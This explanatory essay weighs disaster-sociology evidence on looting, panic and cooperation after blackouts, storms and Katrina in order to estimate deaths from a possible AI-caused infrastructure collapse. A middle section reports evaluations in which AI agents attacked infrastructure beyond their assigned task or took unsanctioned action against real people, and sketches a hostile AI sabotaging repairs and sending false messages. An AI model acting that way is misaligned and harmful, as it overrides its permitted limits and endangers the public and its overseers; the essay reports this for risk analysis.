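# Violence or cooperation after infrastructure failure, and what it means for estimates of deaths from an AI-caused collapse

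## What is the question, and why do death estimates depend on it?

Modern cities depend on electricity, treated water, fuel, communications and food from outside. Infrastructure failure means the loss of any of these over a whole region or more. Solar storms, wars and pandemics could cause it, and some researchers fear that a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system, one that pursues goals its makers never intended, could too. The number of people who would die depends partly on physical facts, such as the size of food stocks and the time that repairs take, and partly on what the survivors do. Sociologists who study earthquakes, floods and storms mostly report that people help one another, but the history of famines and civil wars includes a good deal of robbery, extortion and killing. Anyone who estimates the deaths has to decide, openly or not, which of these records to rely on.

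The right choice between helping a neighbour and robbing him may change as the weeks pass. In a hypothetical inland city of one million people, the power fails, as it does across the surrounding region. After a day the traffic lights are out and the hospitals run on generators, but water still flows in most districts because the tanks were full, and nearly everyone has food at home. Helping a neighbour takes an evening and some torch batteries, while robbing him gains little because the power may be back tomorrow.

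Two weeks after the infrastructure fails, the generators are short of diesel, the pumps have stopped, the shops are empty and people with diabetes are running low on medication. Most residents now depend on food that others bring them. How many die depends heavily on whether lorry drivers keep driving and whether people along the road let them through.

After six months, the city's stored food is gone. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that stored food would last only a few months and would probably run out before industry recovered, given how little anyone has prepared. Many residents have left on foot. Those who remain depend on a harvest planted with little diesel or fertiliser, and sharing a meal may mean that their own children go without. If people cooperated on the first day, that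 is weak evidence that they will cooperate now.

### Disasters, catastrophes and kinds of death

Disaster sociologists distinguish disasters from catastrophes by more than size. A disaster leaves outside help and most local institutions working, while a catastrophe does not. E. L. Quarantelli, the founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, set out the distinction in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, a Social Science Research Council essay prompted by Hurricane Katrina.

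He lists six marks of a catastrophe. Most buildings are heavily damaged, including the ones that police and fire crews work from. Local officials cannot do their jobs. Neighbouring towns cannot help, often because the same event has hit them too. Nearly all everyday functions stop at once. National media take over from local ones and filter rumours less, and national politicians become directly involved. His examples show that the scale of damage affects whether people who lose their homes can move in with relatives nearby. Families on St. Croix could not do so after Hurricane Hugo, which destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the island's homes, but people in Mexico City did after the 1985 earthquake, which destroyed less than two per cent of the city's housing.

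A long regional blackout fits this list only in part. It leaves houses and police stations standing. But neighboring towns lose power too, and work, schools, water and telephones all fail together, so it resembles a catastrophe in the ways that matter most for survival.

Quarantelli thought that individuals behave much the same in disasters and catastrophes, seldom panicking and generally helping their neighbours. He expected organisations to do worse in a catastrophe, with slower assessments, poorer information passing between agencies and much more trouble coordinating. This implies that electricity companies would do worse too. But he was describing the period right around impact, and he mostly confined himself to "consensus" situations, which exclude riots and terrorist attacks, in which somebody means to do harm.

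Looting is taking goods from shops or homes during an emergency, such as bread from an abandoned shop to feed a family. Disaster researchers usually find little of it. Predation is living by taking food or goods from others through force or threat, as a gang does when it demands a share of every sack carried along a road. The distinction matters because predation can go on for months and control where food travels, while a burst of looting changes who has the goods and may then stop.

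Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected without the crisis. Violent deaths are those caused directly by weapons, beatings or other deliberate injuries. Indirect deaths are excess deaths from hunger, disease, exposure or lack of care, including those that violence brought about. If robbers shoot a man dead for his flour and his children then starve, his death is violent and theirs are indirect, even though the robbers caused them all. So a low share of violent deaths in a war or famine does not show that violence mattered little there.

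Assumptions about how survivors behave range between two extremes. The cooperation assumption is that they mostly share, keep order and work on repair. The breakdown assumption is that they mostly hoard, rob and fight, so that distribution and repair stop. Real places can fall anywhere between the two, and a place can move from one towards the other. Every estimate of deaths depends on an assumption somewhere in this range. That includes the often repeated claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die after losing the grid, whether or not the people repeating it know what it assumes.

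### How behaviour changes a death toll

Violence raises the death toll most visibly when people kill each other over food or water or in revenge, or when a frightened guard opens fire. Films show these killings, and most people have them in mind when they ask whether society would turn violent.

Food that exists but never reaches the hungry could matter more. If the imaginary city holds enough for thirty days at normal rations, it has 30 million person-days of food, which would last sixty days if everybody shared and accepted half rations. But if a tenth of the residents got hold of half the stock, the other 900,000 people would have 15 million person-days, which would last them only about 33 days at half rations. This could happen without any violence. Hoarding would be enough, and so would fear of hijackers, since drivers who believe in them stay at home whether or not they exist.

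Behaviour also affects how long the emergency lasts. Repair crews need food, fuel, passable roads and enough confidence in their families' safety to leave them for a week. Farmers who expect thieves to take the crop have less reason to plant one, and hungry people eat the seed. Suppose engineers could restore the city's power and deliveries in eight weeks, and the city's food would last that long if people shared it on half rations. If roadblocks, stolen parts and absent staff stretch the repairs to five months, the food runs out about three months too early, however fairly people divide it, and even those who were never robbed go hungry.

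Some of these effects require many more wrongdoers than others. Hoarding would empty every kitchen only if most residents did it, but a few dozen armed men might close a road that a million people depend on. Disaster research mostly describes how the average person behaves, and that behavior could be excellent while food still failed to arrive. Similarly, a few hundred competent people might keep a water plant running for everyone else.

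Denkenberger and colleagues cite a yield of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare per year for farming without industry, and argue that this could feed everyone on Earth. But many people do not live near the fields, and the loss of industry would cripple transport. Their remedies include planting more land near people, fitting ships with sails, and using animals to pull vehicles, each of which would require a great deal of cooperation. If they are right, many of the deaths in even a global failure are avoidable in principle, and the toll depends heavily on whether people can organise in time.

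The same paper describes a much darker hypothetical case, in which a severe pandemic keeps power workers at home until a large blackout follows and the plants cannot restart. Water, telephones and fuel production fail next, and then the deliveries of spare parts that the grid needs. Such failures can follow one another within 24 hours or take days or months. Denkenberger and colleagues say that without preparation, unrest and mass migration would splinter people into smaller and smaller groups until large-scale civilisation collapsed. The engineering failures are easy to follow, but the splintering needs separate evidence because it is a claim about how people would behave.

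### What would be different if an AI system caused it

In most of the cases we can learn from, such as storms and earthquakes, other regions still had working factories, full warehouses and electricians to send. A deliberate AI-caused collapse might leave no such regions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish two ways in which many services can fail together. In common-mode failure, the services share a weakness and fail under similar conditions. In propagation, the loss of one service disrupts another. Common-mode failure is the one that could cut power to distant regions at the same time, because it doesn't require a physical connection between them. The paper is a conceptual analysis without probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that widespread failure would not by itself amount to extinction or permanent collapse.

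Help from abroad would then be scarce, or absent if the failure were global. Even for a regional failure, Denkenberger and colleagues call it uncertain whether other countries would help, do nothing or conquer the affected ones. A death estimate based on relief convoys arriving therefore depends on the most hopeful of these outcomes.

The other difference is that a hostile AI system might keep interfering with repairs for as long as it was running and had access, whereas a hurricane does not return to bring down a repaired line. The system might also send false messages. Sienicki and Sienicki note that unreliable emergency communication can obstruct the response to an infrastructure failure. One of the cheaper remedies that Denkenberger and colleagues propose is a backup radio network to tell people that a plan exists and they need not panic, but it would help only if listeners trusted its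 messages. Wars are partial precedents, because armies also destroy repaired infrastructure. No past case can show whether a non-human enemy would lead people to cooperate or to suspect each other.

Denkenberger and colleagues point out that people might also cut off the world's electricity themselves to stop a rogue artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human tasks at least as well as people can. People might behave quite differently in that case. A government that chose the moment could warn people to store water, keep its repair crews together and protect its spare parts, although it might also have to forbid repairs until the danger had passed. It would need an estimate of the deaths beforehand, because its own decision would cause them. If the estimate was far too high, the government might reject a shutdown that was worth carrying out, and if it was far too low, the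 government might carry out one that wasn't.

### How close present systems are

Published tests show that some AI systems can break into well-protected computers, but not that any could bring down a region's infrastructure and keep it down. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general instruction. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

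Later results support the same conclusion. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional research company, not a power grid, and no human team was defending it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking them as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

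The evidence is mixed on whether a model would do such things unasked. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to attack the infrastructure around its assigned task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of runs. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one evaluation.

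Real disruption has been milder. In November 2026, failures hit American air travel, banks and Microsoft's email within days of each other. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed separate maintenance and technical changes and ruled out a coordinated attack. Some experts told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the causes (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). AI may have contributed indirectly. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that organisations had overloaded old systems by rushing out repairs for flaws that AI models had found.

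In Britain, an attack later that month made online services at the Department for Work and Pensions unavailable, but the department still paid pensions and benefits. The prime minister said that AI had apparently enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding. According to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), nobody has said publicly whether AI assisted human attackers or an agent ran the intrusion itself.

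A search of news coverage from mid-October to early December 2026 found no blackout attributed to an AI system, though this doesn't prove that none occurred. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. For now, evidence on how people behave during long blackouts has to come from failures with other causes.

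## Do people panic and loot after disasters and blackouts?

Sociologists began to study disasters systematically because the American military was preparing for nuclear war. Around 1950, Army planners worried that an attack would fill the roads with screaming crowds, bring out looters and end social order. They could not test this directly, so they looked to storms, fires, floods and explosions as the closest substitutes. According to the blog Atomic Skies (2014), the Army paid the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, $50,000 to send researchers into disaster zones. Most were graduate students in sociology.

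Charles Fritz directed the field teams, and the young Quarantelli worked on them. Before it broke up in 1954, the group interviewed more than 1,000 people about 70 disasters (Stehrenberger 2014). According to the disaster sociologist Drabek, a separate team at the University of Maryland set out to develop ways to prevent panic. The sponsors more or less assumed that the public would be the problem.

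The teams kept finding people who helped each other. According to *Sociology of Disasters* (Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer, 2021), the military soon had its answers and lost interest, and civilian science bodies took over the funding. In 1963 Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University. Its researchers have since completed some 700 "quick response" studies, in which they travel to a disaster soon after it happens, according to the center's *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*.

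This history makes the findings more useful in one respect, because the clients expected panic and so the researchers weren't telling them what they wanted to hear. But the clients also steered the field toward events somewhat like a bombing, such as tornadoes and factory explosions, which makes the findings less useful for a long infrastructure failure. Peek and colleagues say that the early funding led researchers to focus heavily on sudden disasters of the kinds common in the United States and drew attention away from slower emergencies such as famines and epidemics.

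### Panic, rescue and staying at work

*Images of Disaster Behavior*, a working paper by Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), is the best-known summary of the early results. By then their centre had carried out nearly 100 field studies, including some of earthquakes in Japan, Chile and Iran and of tornadoes in ten American states. They also drew on surveys of residents, police files, hospital admissions and Red Cross records. They typically had in mind a sudden disaster in an American city.

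Their claim about panic depends on defining it narrowly, as fleeing without any consideration for other people. Running out of a burning building doesn't count if running is the sensible thing to do. One of the two men had studied panic for about twenty years and could cite, outside the military, only a handful of clear cases that involved more than three or four dozen people. They thought it required an unusual combination of circumstances: people believe they are trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, the danger is sudden and those nearby have abandoned them. A nightclub fire might occasionally meet those conditions, but a regional power failure wouldn't, except perhaps in a few lifts and tunnels.

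People who flee usually take others with them. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92 per cent of families left together. Officials generally have more trouble getting people to leave at all. Before Hurricane Carla hit in 1961, more than half a million people left coastal areas of Texas and Louisiana, but most residents stayed in their own areas despite days of intensive warnings.

Newspapers reported that 100,000 people had fled Hurricane Carla "in near panic", and a British paper announced "Panic Kills 300" after a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) compares such reports with what investigators later found. At the supper club, they found that staff with no fire training had gone back into the burning building to get people out, and 76 per cent of the surviving patrons said that staff had helped them.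 Most of the dead were in a room that held three times as many people as its exits could handle. The comedians performing there had continued their act after somebody announced the fire.

The evidence on rescue is stronger, because researchers could count who pulled people out. After a tornado struck Flint and Beecher, Michigan, in 1953, residents and people from the surrounding area found between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties and got them to hospital within three or four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. After a tornado in Wichita Falls, Texas, in 1979, only 13 per cent of rescued victims said their rescuer seemed to belong to an emergency service, and 59 per cent of the uninjured victims interviewed had helped somebody within minutes. Bystanders' share of rescues varies with the event and how it is counted. Auf der Heide puts their share of search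 and rescue at 29 per cent after one tornado and 67 per cent after flash floods in Texas.

In a long blackout, whether people turn up to work matters even more. Planners in the 1950s and 1960s feared that police officers, nurses and engineers would go home to their families. Quarantelli and Dynes report that their centre had interviewed more than 3,000 organisation staff across nearly 100 disasters and never found anyone who had abandoned an important emergency job out of anxiety.

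That result is remarkable, but some of the reasons given for it would not hold in a regional failure. A police captain worried about his children could radio officers across town and ask them to check on the family. Police forces, fire brigades and hospitals run around the clock, so they have two or three times the staff they need at any one moment, and the off-duty shifts come in to help. A grid operator may have far fewer people who can do a particular job. By the third week, an engineer whose family has nothing to eat also has a much stronger reason to stay home than someone who is only worried about their family.

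### What happens to crime

*The NORC Research on the Arkansas Tornado* was the largest field study in NORC's programme and is one of the more careful attempts to count looting. The tornado struck in 1952 and left about 1,000 of the 1,200 residents of the worst-hit town homeless. NORC asked a random sample of people there and nearby whether they had lost anything to looters. Nine per cent thought their household had, but a third of those weren't sure, because the missing things might have blown away or been buried under the rubble. Fifty-eight per cent had heard that looters had robbed somebody else, but the researchers on the scene could verify only two major thefts, of a cash register and a piano.

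Police records also show crime falling after some disasters. Major crimes in New Orleans were about 26 per cent lower in September 1965, when Hurricane Betsy struck, than in September 1964, and reported burglaries fell from 617 to 425. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, crime fell by 18 per cent from the previous year in the affected areas, compared with less than 7 per cent nationally.

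A sceptic could reasonably distrust any one of these figures. Many residents had left, which removes both thieves and victims, the police were busy, and people who have lost their roof may not bother to report a stolen radio. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, grants that officers overlook some offences in an emergency, but he doubts that this explains a fall across nearly every kind of crime. He adds that researchers who survey residents don't find large numbers of unreported victims. Police figures and resident surveys have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that crime really fell.

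Fraud is more common than looting, but it comes later. Quarantelli notes false damage claims, stolen relief supplies and contractors who take payment and never do the repairs, sometimes on a large scale. He also allows that thefts during the emergency would be high in one kind of place, where people already steal a great deal and their neighbours hardly object. The disaster might not change the rate of theft there, but outsiders would blame the disaster for it.

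Later sociologists have criticized the early research. Peek and colleagues describe a "good news" frame that early researchers adopted partly to counter myths about panic, and that obscured harmful behavior. More recent work has found increased violence against women, conflict between groups and discrimination against minorities after disasters. Counts of looting would miss most of this. The newer work does not overturn the findings on rescue or looting, but it makes "people behave well in disasters" too broad a claim.

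### Why looting in riots is different

Americans in the late 1960s had seen a lot of looting on television, during the riots in Detroit, Newark and other cities. Quarantelli and Dynes argued from 1968 onwards that this looting was different in kind from the thefts that occasionally follow a tornado. *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994) sets out the contrast in full. After a disaster, the few looters usually come from outside the community and act alone and in secret, and residents condemn them. In a riot, the looters are local people who act openly in groups and choose particular targets, and many of their neighbours approve.

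A shopkeeper keeps his stock partly because everyone nearby agrees that it is his. After a disaster, people tend to agree more about who needs what. They lend their trucks, and nobody considers it burglary when rescuers break into a locked building to search it. In a riot, many people in a neighbourhood temporarily stop recognising owners' claims, often as part of a much older quarrel. Riots therefore fall outside Quarantelli's "consensus" situations.

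This describes the two patterns well but is less helpful for predicting which one will occur. We can know that a transformer has failed without knowing whether residents will treat the failure as a shared misfortune or as an opportunity to loot. If we classify an event only after seeing whether people loot, the rule that disasters don't produce looting can never be wrong. Blackouts are a good test because behaviour can differ even when the physical event is nearly the same.

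### Three blackouts in New York

The power failed across much of the American north-east and Ontario on the evening of 9 November 1965. New York was dark for up to about thirteen hours, and the night is famous mainly for strangers directing traffic and helping each other out of the subway. On 13 July 1977 a smaller failure, mostly in the city itself, lasted about 25 hours. Looters and vandals damaged some 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires and the police made about 3,800 arrests. A third failure, on 14 August 2003, cut power to around 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Parts of New York had no power for about 29 hours, and there was only scattered looting.

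Duration can't explain the difference, because the quiet blackout of 2003 lasted longer than the violent one of 1977. The extent of the failure can't explain it either, because the 1965 blackout was also quiet and, according to the American magazine Reason, took down far more of the grid than the one in 1977.

Poverty and policing better explain why New York had more looting in the 1977 blackout than in those of 1965 and 2003. In 1977 the city was in a heatwave and coming out of a fiscal crisis in which it had laid off thousands of police officers, and unemployment was high in the neighbourhoods where most of the looting occurred. By 2003 it had a much larger police force and much less crime. But poverty alone doesn't explain the difference, because the city had poor neighbourhoods in all three years, and Harlem had seen riots in the summer of 1964.

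Another possible explanation is the time of day. The power failed at about 5:30 p.m. in 1965 and shortly after 4 p.m. in 2003, when shopkeepers were still at work and could lock up or stand guard. In 1977 it failed at about 9:30 p.m., when most had gone home. People may also have learned from the 1965 blackout. Reason quotes a Harlem rioter in 1977 who thought that he and others had "made a mistake in '65" and meant to do better this time. Three blackouts are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, and they probably worked together.

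The number of looters is also easy to overestimate. New York had about seven million residents in 1977, and the police arrested roughly one in 1,850 of them. Even if there were twenty looters for every person arrested, only about one per cent of the city took part. But 1,600 shops still needed new windows and stock, even if everyone else was as helpful as in 1965. In a longer failure, those shops would not have reopened quickly, and the residents who had stayed at home would have had to get food elsewhere.

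### St Croix, Concepción and Maracaibo

Hurricane Hugo hit St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, in September 1989. Looting began almost immediately and continued for several days, until federal troops arrived. Youth gangs started it at the large shops, and residents of all kinds then joined in, but looters mostly left private homes and hospitals alone. Quarantelli accepts this as a real exception, a natural disaster that produced the looting pattern of a riot, and attributes it to an extremely unusual combination of social circumstances.

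Researchers have proposed several causes for the looting on St Croix after Hurricane Hugo. The storm had wrecked nearly every building, and local officials were ineffective, so people had little hope of early help. The island already had a lot of crime, sharp class divisions and a corrupt police force. Hugo also hit other Caribbean islands and the Carolinas, where nothing similar happened, which suggests that the storm alone was not enough. But all the proposed causes were present on St Croix at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Arrest counts also can't be used to measure the scale of such events, because police make no arrests when they have stopped working.

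Looting can happen in well-governed countries too, as it did in Chile after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake of 27 February 2010. Within a day or so, crowds in Concepción were emptying supermarkets. The shops had shut, the power and water were off, and the national government was slow to send help. Some people took milk and flour, and others took televisions. Residents put up barricades and guarded their streets with sticks and guns. The looting subsided after two or three days, once the government had brought in the army and imposed a curfew. Other damaged towns stayed calmer, and researchers have linked the difference to low trust among Concepción's residents before the earthquake.

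The economist Jorge García Hombrados, in *The Lasting Effects of Natural Disasters on Property Crime* (2020), compared the areas of Chile that the same earthquake shook hardest with other parts of the country. Property crime fell in the hardest-shaken areas relative to the others in the year of the earthquake, and was still lower four years later. He links this to stronger community life and to neighbours who organised to prevent crime.

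A region can have looting just after a disaster and fewer burglaries in the years that follow. A few days of looting barely change a year's figures, and the looting may have led neighbours to organise. But an annual average could hide the days that matter for an estimate of deaths, if looters empty the food warehouses on those days. It also matters that in Chile the army came, the supermarkets were restocked, and the neighbours who kept burglars away for the next four years had working shops, courts and police.

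Maracaibo, Venezuela's second city, was far less able to cope when a national blackout began on 7 March 2019. The blackout lasted most of a week there. Crowds began looting on a large scale on about the third day, and local business leaders later counted around 500 looted businesses. Shopkeepers complained that soldiers had stood by and watched. Venezuelans had already endured years of shortages and power cuts. Hyperinflation had made banknotes so scarce that most people paid by card, and the card machines needed electricity, so even families with money in the bank couldn't buy the food still on the shelves.

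Maracaibo is a more worrying precedent than New York because the looting there started later. In New York in 1977, looting began within hours, before the blackout could have made anyone hungry. In Maracaibo it began after several days without water, refrigeration or working payment systems, in a city where many households already had little stored food. A long infrastructure failure would create those conditions in places that don't have them now. Hunger doesn't fully explain the looting in Maracaibo, though, because the crowds also took or destroyed things with no survival value.

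In these cases, looting spread where several problems coincided: deep inequality, a good deal of existing crime, weak or distrusted police, and little expectation of help. Emergency Planning's *Looting* (2011), a blog post on supposed disaster myths, is about right that looting is absent or unimportant in many disasters but a real factor in some. There are too few exceptions to calculate a percentage, but enough to rule out an estimate that assumes no looting anywhere, particularly one that covers hundreds of cities.

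### Two long outages in 2026

Most recent blackouts, including the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, have resembled those of 1965 and 2003. Two outages in 2026 lasted longer. In January, two high-voltage towers collapsed in Nelson Mandela Bay, the South African metropolitan area that includes Gqeberha, and officials expected repairs to take about ten days. Some pumping stations also failed, so parts of the area lost water.

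By the fourth day, the local newspaper, The Herald, was reporting widespread mutual aid. A householder with a borehole let neighbours draw water from taps on his boundary wall. An ice company stored residents' frozen food for free. A home for 66 frail old people received enough donated water to cope until the mains came back, though its phones were dead and its staff were close to breaking point.

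Gqeberha has serious poverty and violent crime, so this counts against the idea that either leads directly to disorder during a blackout. But the article is about kindness and contains no crime figures. According to the article, officials also partly blamed vandalism for the collapse of the towers. The city's crews were replacing them with single poles that are harder to vandalise.

Plenty of help also came from outside the affected districts. The municipality sent out 23 water trucks and asked a charity for more. Some restaurants had generators and were open.

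In Gary, Indiana, a storm on 11 August 2026 caused what the local utility called the largest outage in its history. Ten days later, about 20,000 customers there still had no power. In *I Grew Up in Gary*, Anderson (2026) describes driving through dark towns looking for somewhere to work. At intersections without traffic lights, he had to hope the other driver was patient and decent. He rationed his phone battery, washed in cold water and lay awake in the heat.

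He compares it to an apocalyptic film, but he also spent hours sitting in his car with the air conditioning running, burning petrol that somebody was still supplying. His essay is one man's account, so it can't establish how much crime there was. It is more useful for showing what a bad outage feels like while fuel and food are still coming in from the next state.

### Would people behave the same way without outside help?

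The main objection to applying any of this research to a long infrastructure failure is that the events were short and help was on its way. Thompson made a similar point about nuclear war in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*. He thought past disasters could suggest how survivors would behave, but that a local explosion or fire gives only a partial view of reactions that a nuclear war would repeat across whole continents.

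The early researchers' own figures show how much the helpful behaviour depended on surplus. Quarantelli and Dynes imagine a community of 100,000 in which a disaster destroys the homes of 10,000. The other 90,000 can take them in. They also say that households, shops and warehouses usually hold enough food to feed a community for several weeks. After the 1953 tornado in Waco, Texas, hardly anyone had a reason to rob a neighbour for food, because so much arrived that one of the major tasks was getting rid of thousands of donated sandwiches before they became dangerous. Auf der Heide remarks that donated goods generally far exceed anything that looters could take.

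The sociologists reply that people under severe and repeated stress do not turn into a mob, and their evidence covers much more than tornadoes. Quarantelli and Dynes point to civilians and soldiers in wartime, who mostly kept trying to solve their problems together. Fritz went further in *Disasters and Mental Health*, written in 1961 after he had spent 18 years observing people in war and disaster, and published in 1996. He asked why large-scale disasters produce such mentally healthy conditions, and answered that a shared danger gives people a common purpose and makes the usual divisions between them seem less important.

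The influenza pandemic of 1918 also supports them. It killed more than half a million Americans, and people who helped the sick risked catching the disease. According to the history that Auf der Heide cites, 1,500 nurses volunteered before there was money to pay them, and untrained people carried food into tenements where whole families were ill. So people can cooperate even when helping is dangerous and the emergency lasts more than a few days.

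I find no case among these in which the helpers were themselves running out of food. The British and German governments kept feeding their bombed cities, and farms and railways kept working during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Fritz's explanation also suggests that cooperation may not extend to food shortages, because people can share a danger such as bombing or influenza without competing for anything scarce, while hungry families compete for the same food. Quarantelli's 1988 summary deals mainly with sudden disasters in the United States, though some readers have applied it more broadly.

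Haiti in January 2010 came closer to the missing case. The earthquake devastated the capital of a country where more than half the population already lived on less than a dollar a day, and damage to the airport slowed the arrival of aid. Reporters saw looting and at least one lynching of an accused looter, while police officers stood aside. After attacks on aid deliveries, the World Food Programme's trucks travelled with armed escorts. But in most of the city, people who had very little shared food, put up shelters and carried the dead. They kept this up through days of hunger and thirst, longer than the sceptics would have predicted, but a regional failure might last for months.

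## What happened in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina?

Many people who expect violence after an infrastructure failure have New Orleans in mind. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of the city, and tens of thousands of residents waited days for help without power or clean water. Journalists reported that gangs were murdering and raping people in the shelters. Most of those stories turned out to be false or unsupported. But people did loot shops, and police officers and white vigilantes did shoot black residents, killing at least three.

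### From the storm to the evacuation

Katrina came ashore on Monday 29 August, and the levees protecting the city broke. Residents who had stayed climbed onto roofs or took shelter in two large buildings. About 30,000 people ended up in the Superdome stadium and 10,000 to 20,000 in the Convention Center. Looting had begun by Monday afternoon, when the local newspaper, the Times-Picayune, reported that men and women were carrying boxes of clothes and shoes out of a shop.

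At first, Governor Kathleen Blanco insisted that search and rescue come before everything else. By Wednesday 31 August crowds had broken into shops on Canal Street, and people in the Superdome were forcing open snack stands and vending machines to find food. Blanco and Mayor Ray Nagin then told the police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on saving lives, according to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), an analysis of how three newspapers covered the first two weeks.

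On Thursday 1 September, police closed a bridge to people trying to walk out of the city, and a resident of the Algiers Point neighbourhood fired a shotgun at three black men. The police superintendent, Eddie Compass, said armed thugs had taken over the Convention Center and driven back eight squads of officers.

On Friday Blanco warned looters that National Guard troops fresh from Iraq had arrived with their rifles "locked and loaded". Around noon, 1,000 soldiers and police officers in full battle gear entered the Convention Center and took control in 20 minutes, meeting no resistance. Hundreds of buses were on their way to evacuate both shelters. The same day a police officer shot Henry Glover, and on Sunday 4 September other officers shot six people on the Danziger Bridge. By 13 September the military had sent more than 72,000 people to the region, its largest deployment for any American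 natural disaster.

### What investigators found in the shelters

Four weeks after the storm, two Times-Picayune reporters asked soldiers, doctors, prosecutors and police officers which stories from the shelters they could confirm. The Seattle Times also ran the article, as *Reports of anarchy at Superdome overstated* (2005).

| What people reported at the time | What officials could confirm four weeks later |
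|---|---|
| 200 bodies in the Superdome | Six bodies: four natural deaths, one overdose and one apparent suicide |
| 30 or 40 bodies in a freezer at the Convention Center | Four bodies in the whole building, one of them apparently a murder victim |
| Hundreds of armed gang members killing and raping people in the Superdome | No murders and one shooting, in which a guardsman under attack with a metal rod accidentally shot himself in the leg |
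| Shootouts between police and criminals in both shelters | Compass admitted that his earlier statements were false |
| Dozens of rapes, many of small children | Neither confirmed nor ruled out |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency believed the first of these reports and sent a refrigerated lorry and three doctors to collect the dead. The district attorney, Eddie Jordan, had thought that at least 40 or 50 people had been murdered at the two sites, but the authorities had confirmed only four murders in the whole city.

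Thevenot, one of the two reporters, had helped spread the freezer story. He writes in *Myth Making in New Orleans* that he heard it from Arkansas guardsmen, who had heard it in the food line outside a casino a block away. A later review by the Arkansas Guard found that no soldier had seen the bodies.

The evidence on rape is much weaker than the evidence on murder. Several people told the Times-Picayune that they had witnessed rapes, but the police said they knew nothing about them. Victims often do not report rape even when there is a working police station, and within a week the authorities had scattered the witnesses across the country. *Whatever happened at the Superdome and the Convention Center*, a column in Mother Jones, argued that so many people had come forward that some of the accounts were almost certainly true. Nobody knows how many people were raped, which does not mean that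 the reports were a myth.

Conditions inside the Convention Center were still frightening. Its manager, who stayed until Thursday with 35 staff, said thieves had hot-wired 75 forklifts and electric carts and taken food and alcohol. He heard distant gunshots about six times, but neither he nor his staff saw a violent crime. A Florida homicide detective stuck in the building told the Southeast Missourian that he had seen a couple of fistfights and no murders. He had also seen people die, most likely from heat and lack of water.

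### What the false reports did

Compass later admitted that rumours had often crippled the response, because the police kept sending scarce officers to emergencies that did not exist. Similar rumours led the Guard to assemble its 1,000-man force for the Convention Center while the people inside were short of water.

The rumours also kept rescuers away from people who needed them. The New York Times reporters Jim Dwyer and Christopher Drew described a team of paramedics who waited nearly ten hours to enter Slidell, a town across the lake from New Orleans, because a state trooper had reported that an armed mob was seizing boats. The mob turned out to be two men escaping their flooded street.

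On 1 September, police closed the bridge from New Orleans to the west bank of the Mississippi, where the suburb of Gretna had escaped the flood. Officers from Gretna and other forces turned back people leaving the city on foot, and one officer fired a shotgun over their heads. Gretna's police chief defended the closure by saying that his town had no food, water or shelter to offer and that he had to keep it safe. A grand jury later declined to indict anyone. The people on the bridge could go back and wait for buses from outside the region. If a whole region had lost power and fuel, a town that closed its road could have trapped them for as long as its officers kept it closed.

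### The killings by police

Police who shot civilians on the Danziger Bridge said that they had come under fire while responding to a report of fellow officers down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 former New Orleans police officers plead guilty* (2016). A federal jury rejected that account after a month-long trial. According to the summary of the evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Orleans Police Officers Convicted of Civil Rights Violations*, four officers opened fire on an unarmed family, the Bartholomews, and those with them, killing 17-year-old James Brissette and wounding four others. Minutes later, at the other end of the bridge, an officer fatally shot Ronald Madison, a 40-year-old man with severe mental disabilities, in the back as he ran away.

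The officers arrested Ronald's brother Lance on eight counts of attempting to kill police. He spent more than three weeks in jail. A police supervisor, Arthur Kaufman, brought a gun from his own home, claimed he had found it at the bridge, and invented witnesses who supported the officers.

In 2011 the jury convicted all five men, and the judge gave the four shooters between 38 and 65 years in prison. He later threw out the convictions because of misconduct by prosecutors. In 2016 the five pleaded guilty in return for shorter sentences. The shooters received seven to twelve years and Kaufman received three, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Former New Orleans Police Officers Plead Guilty and are Sentenced*.

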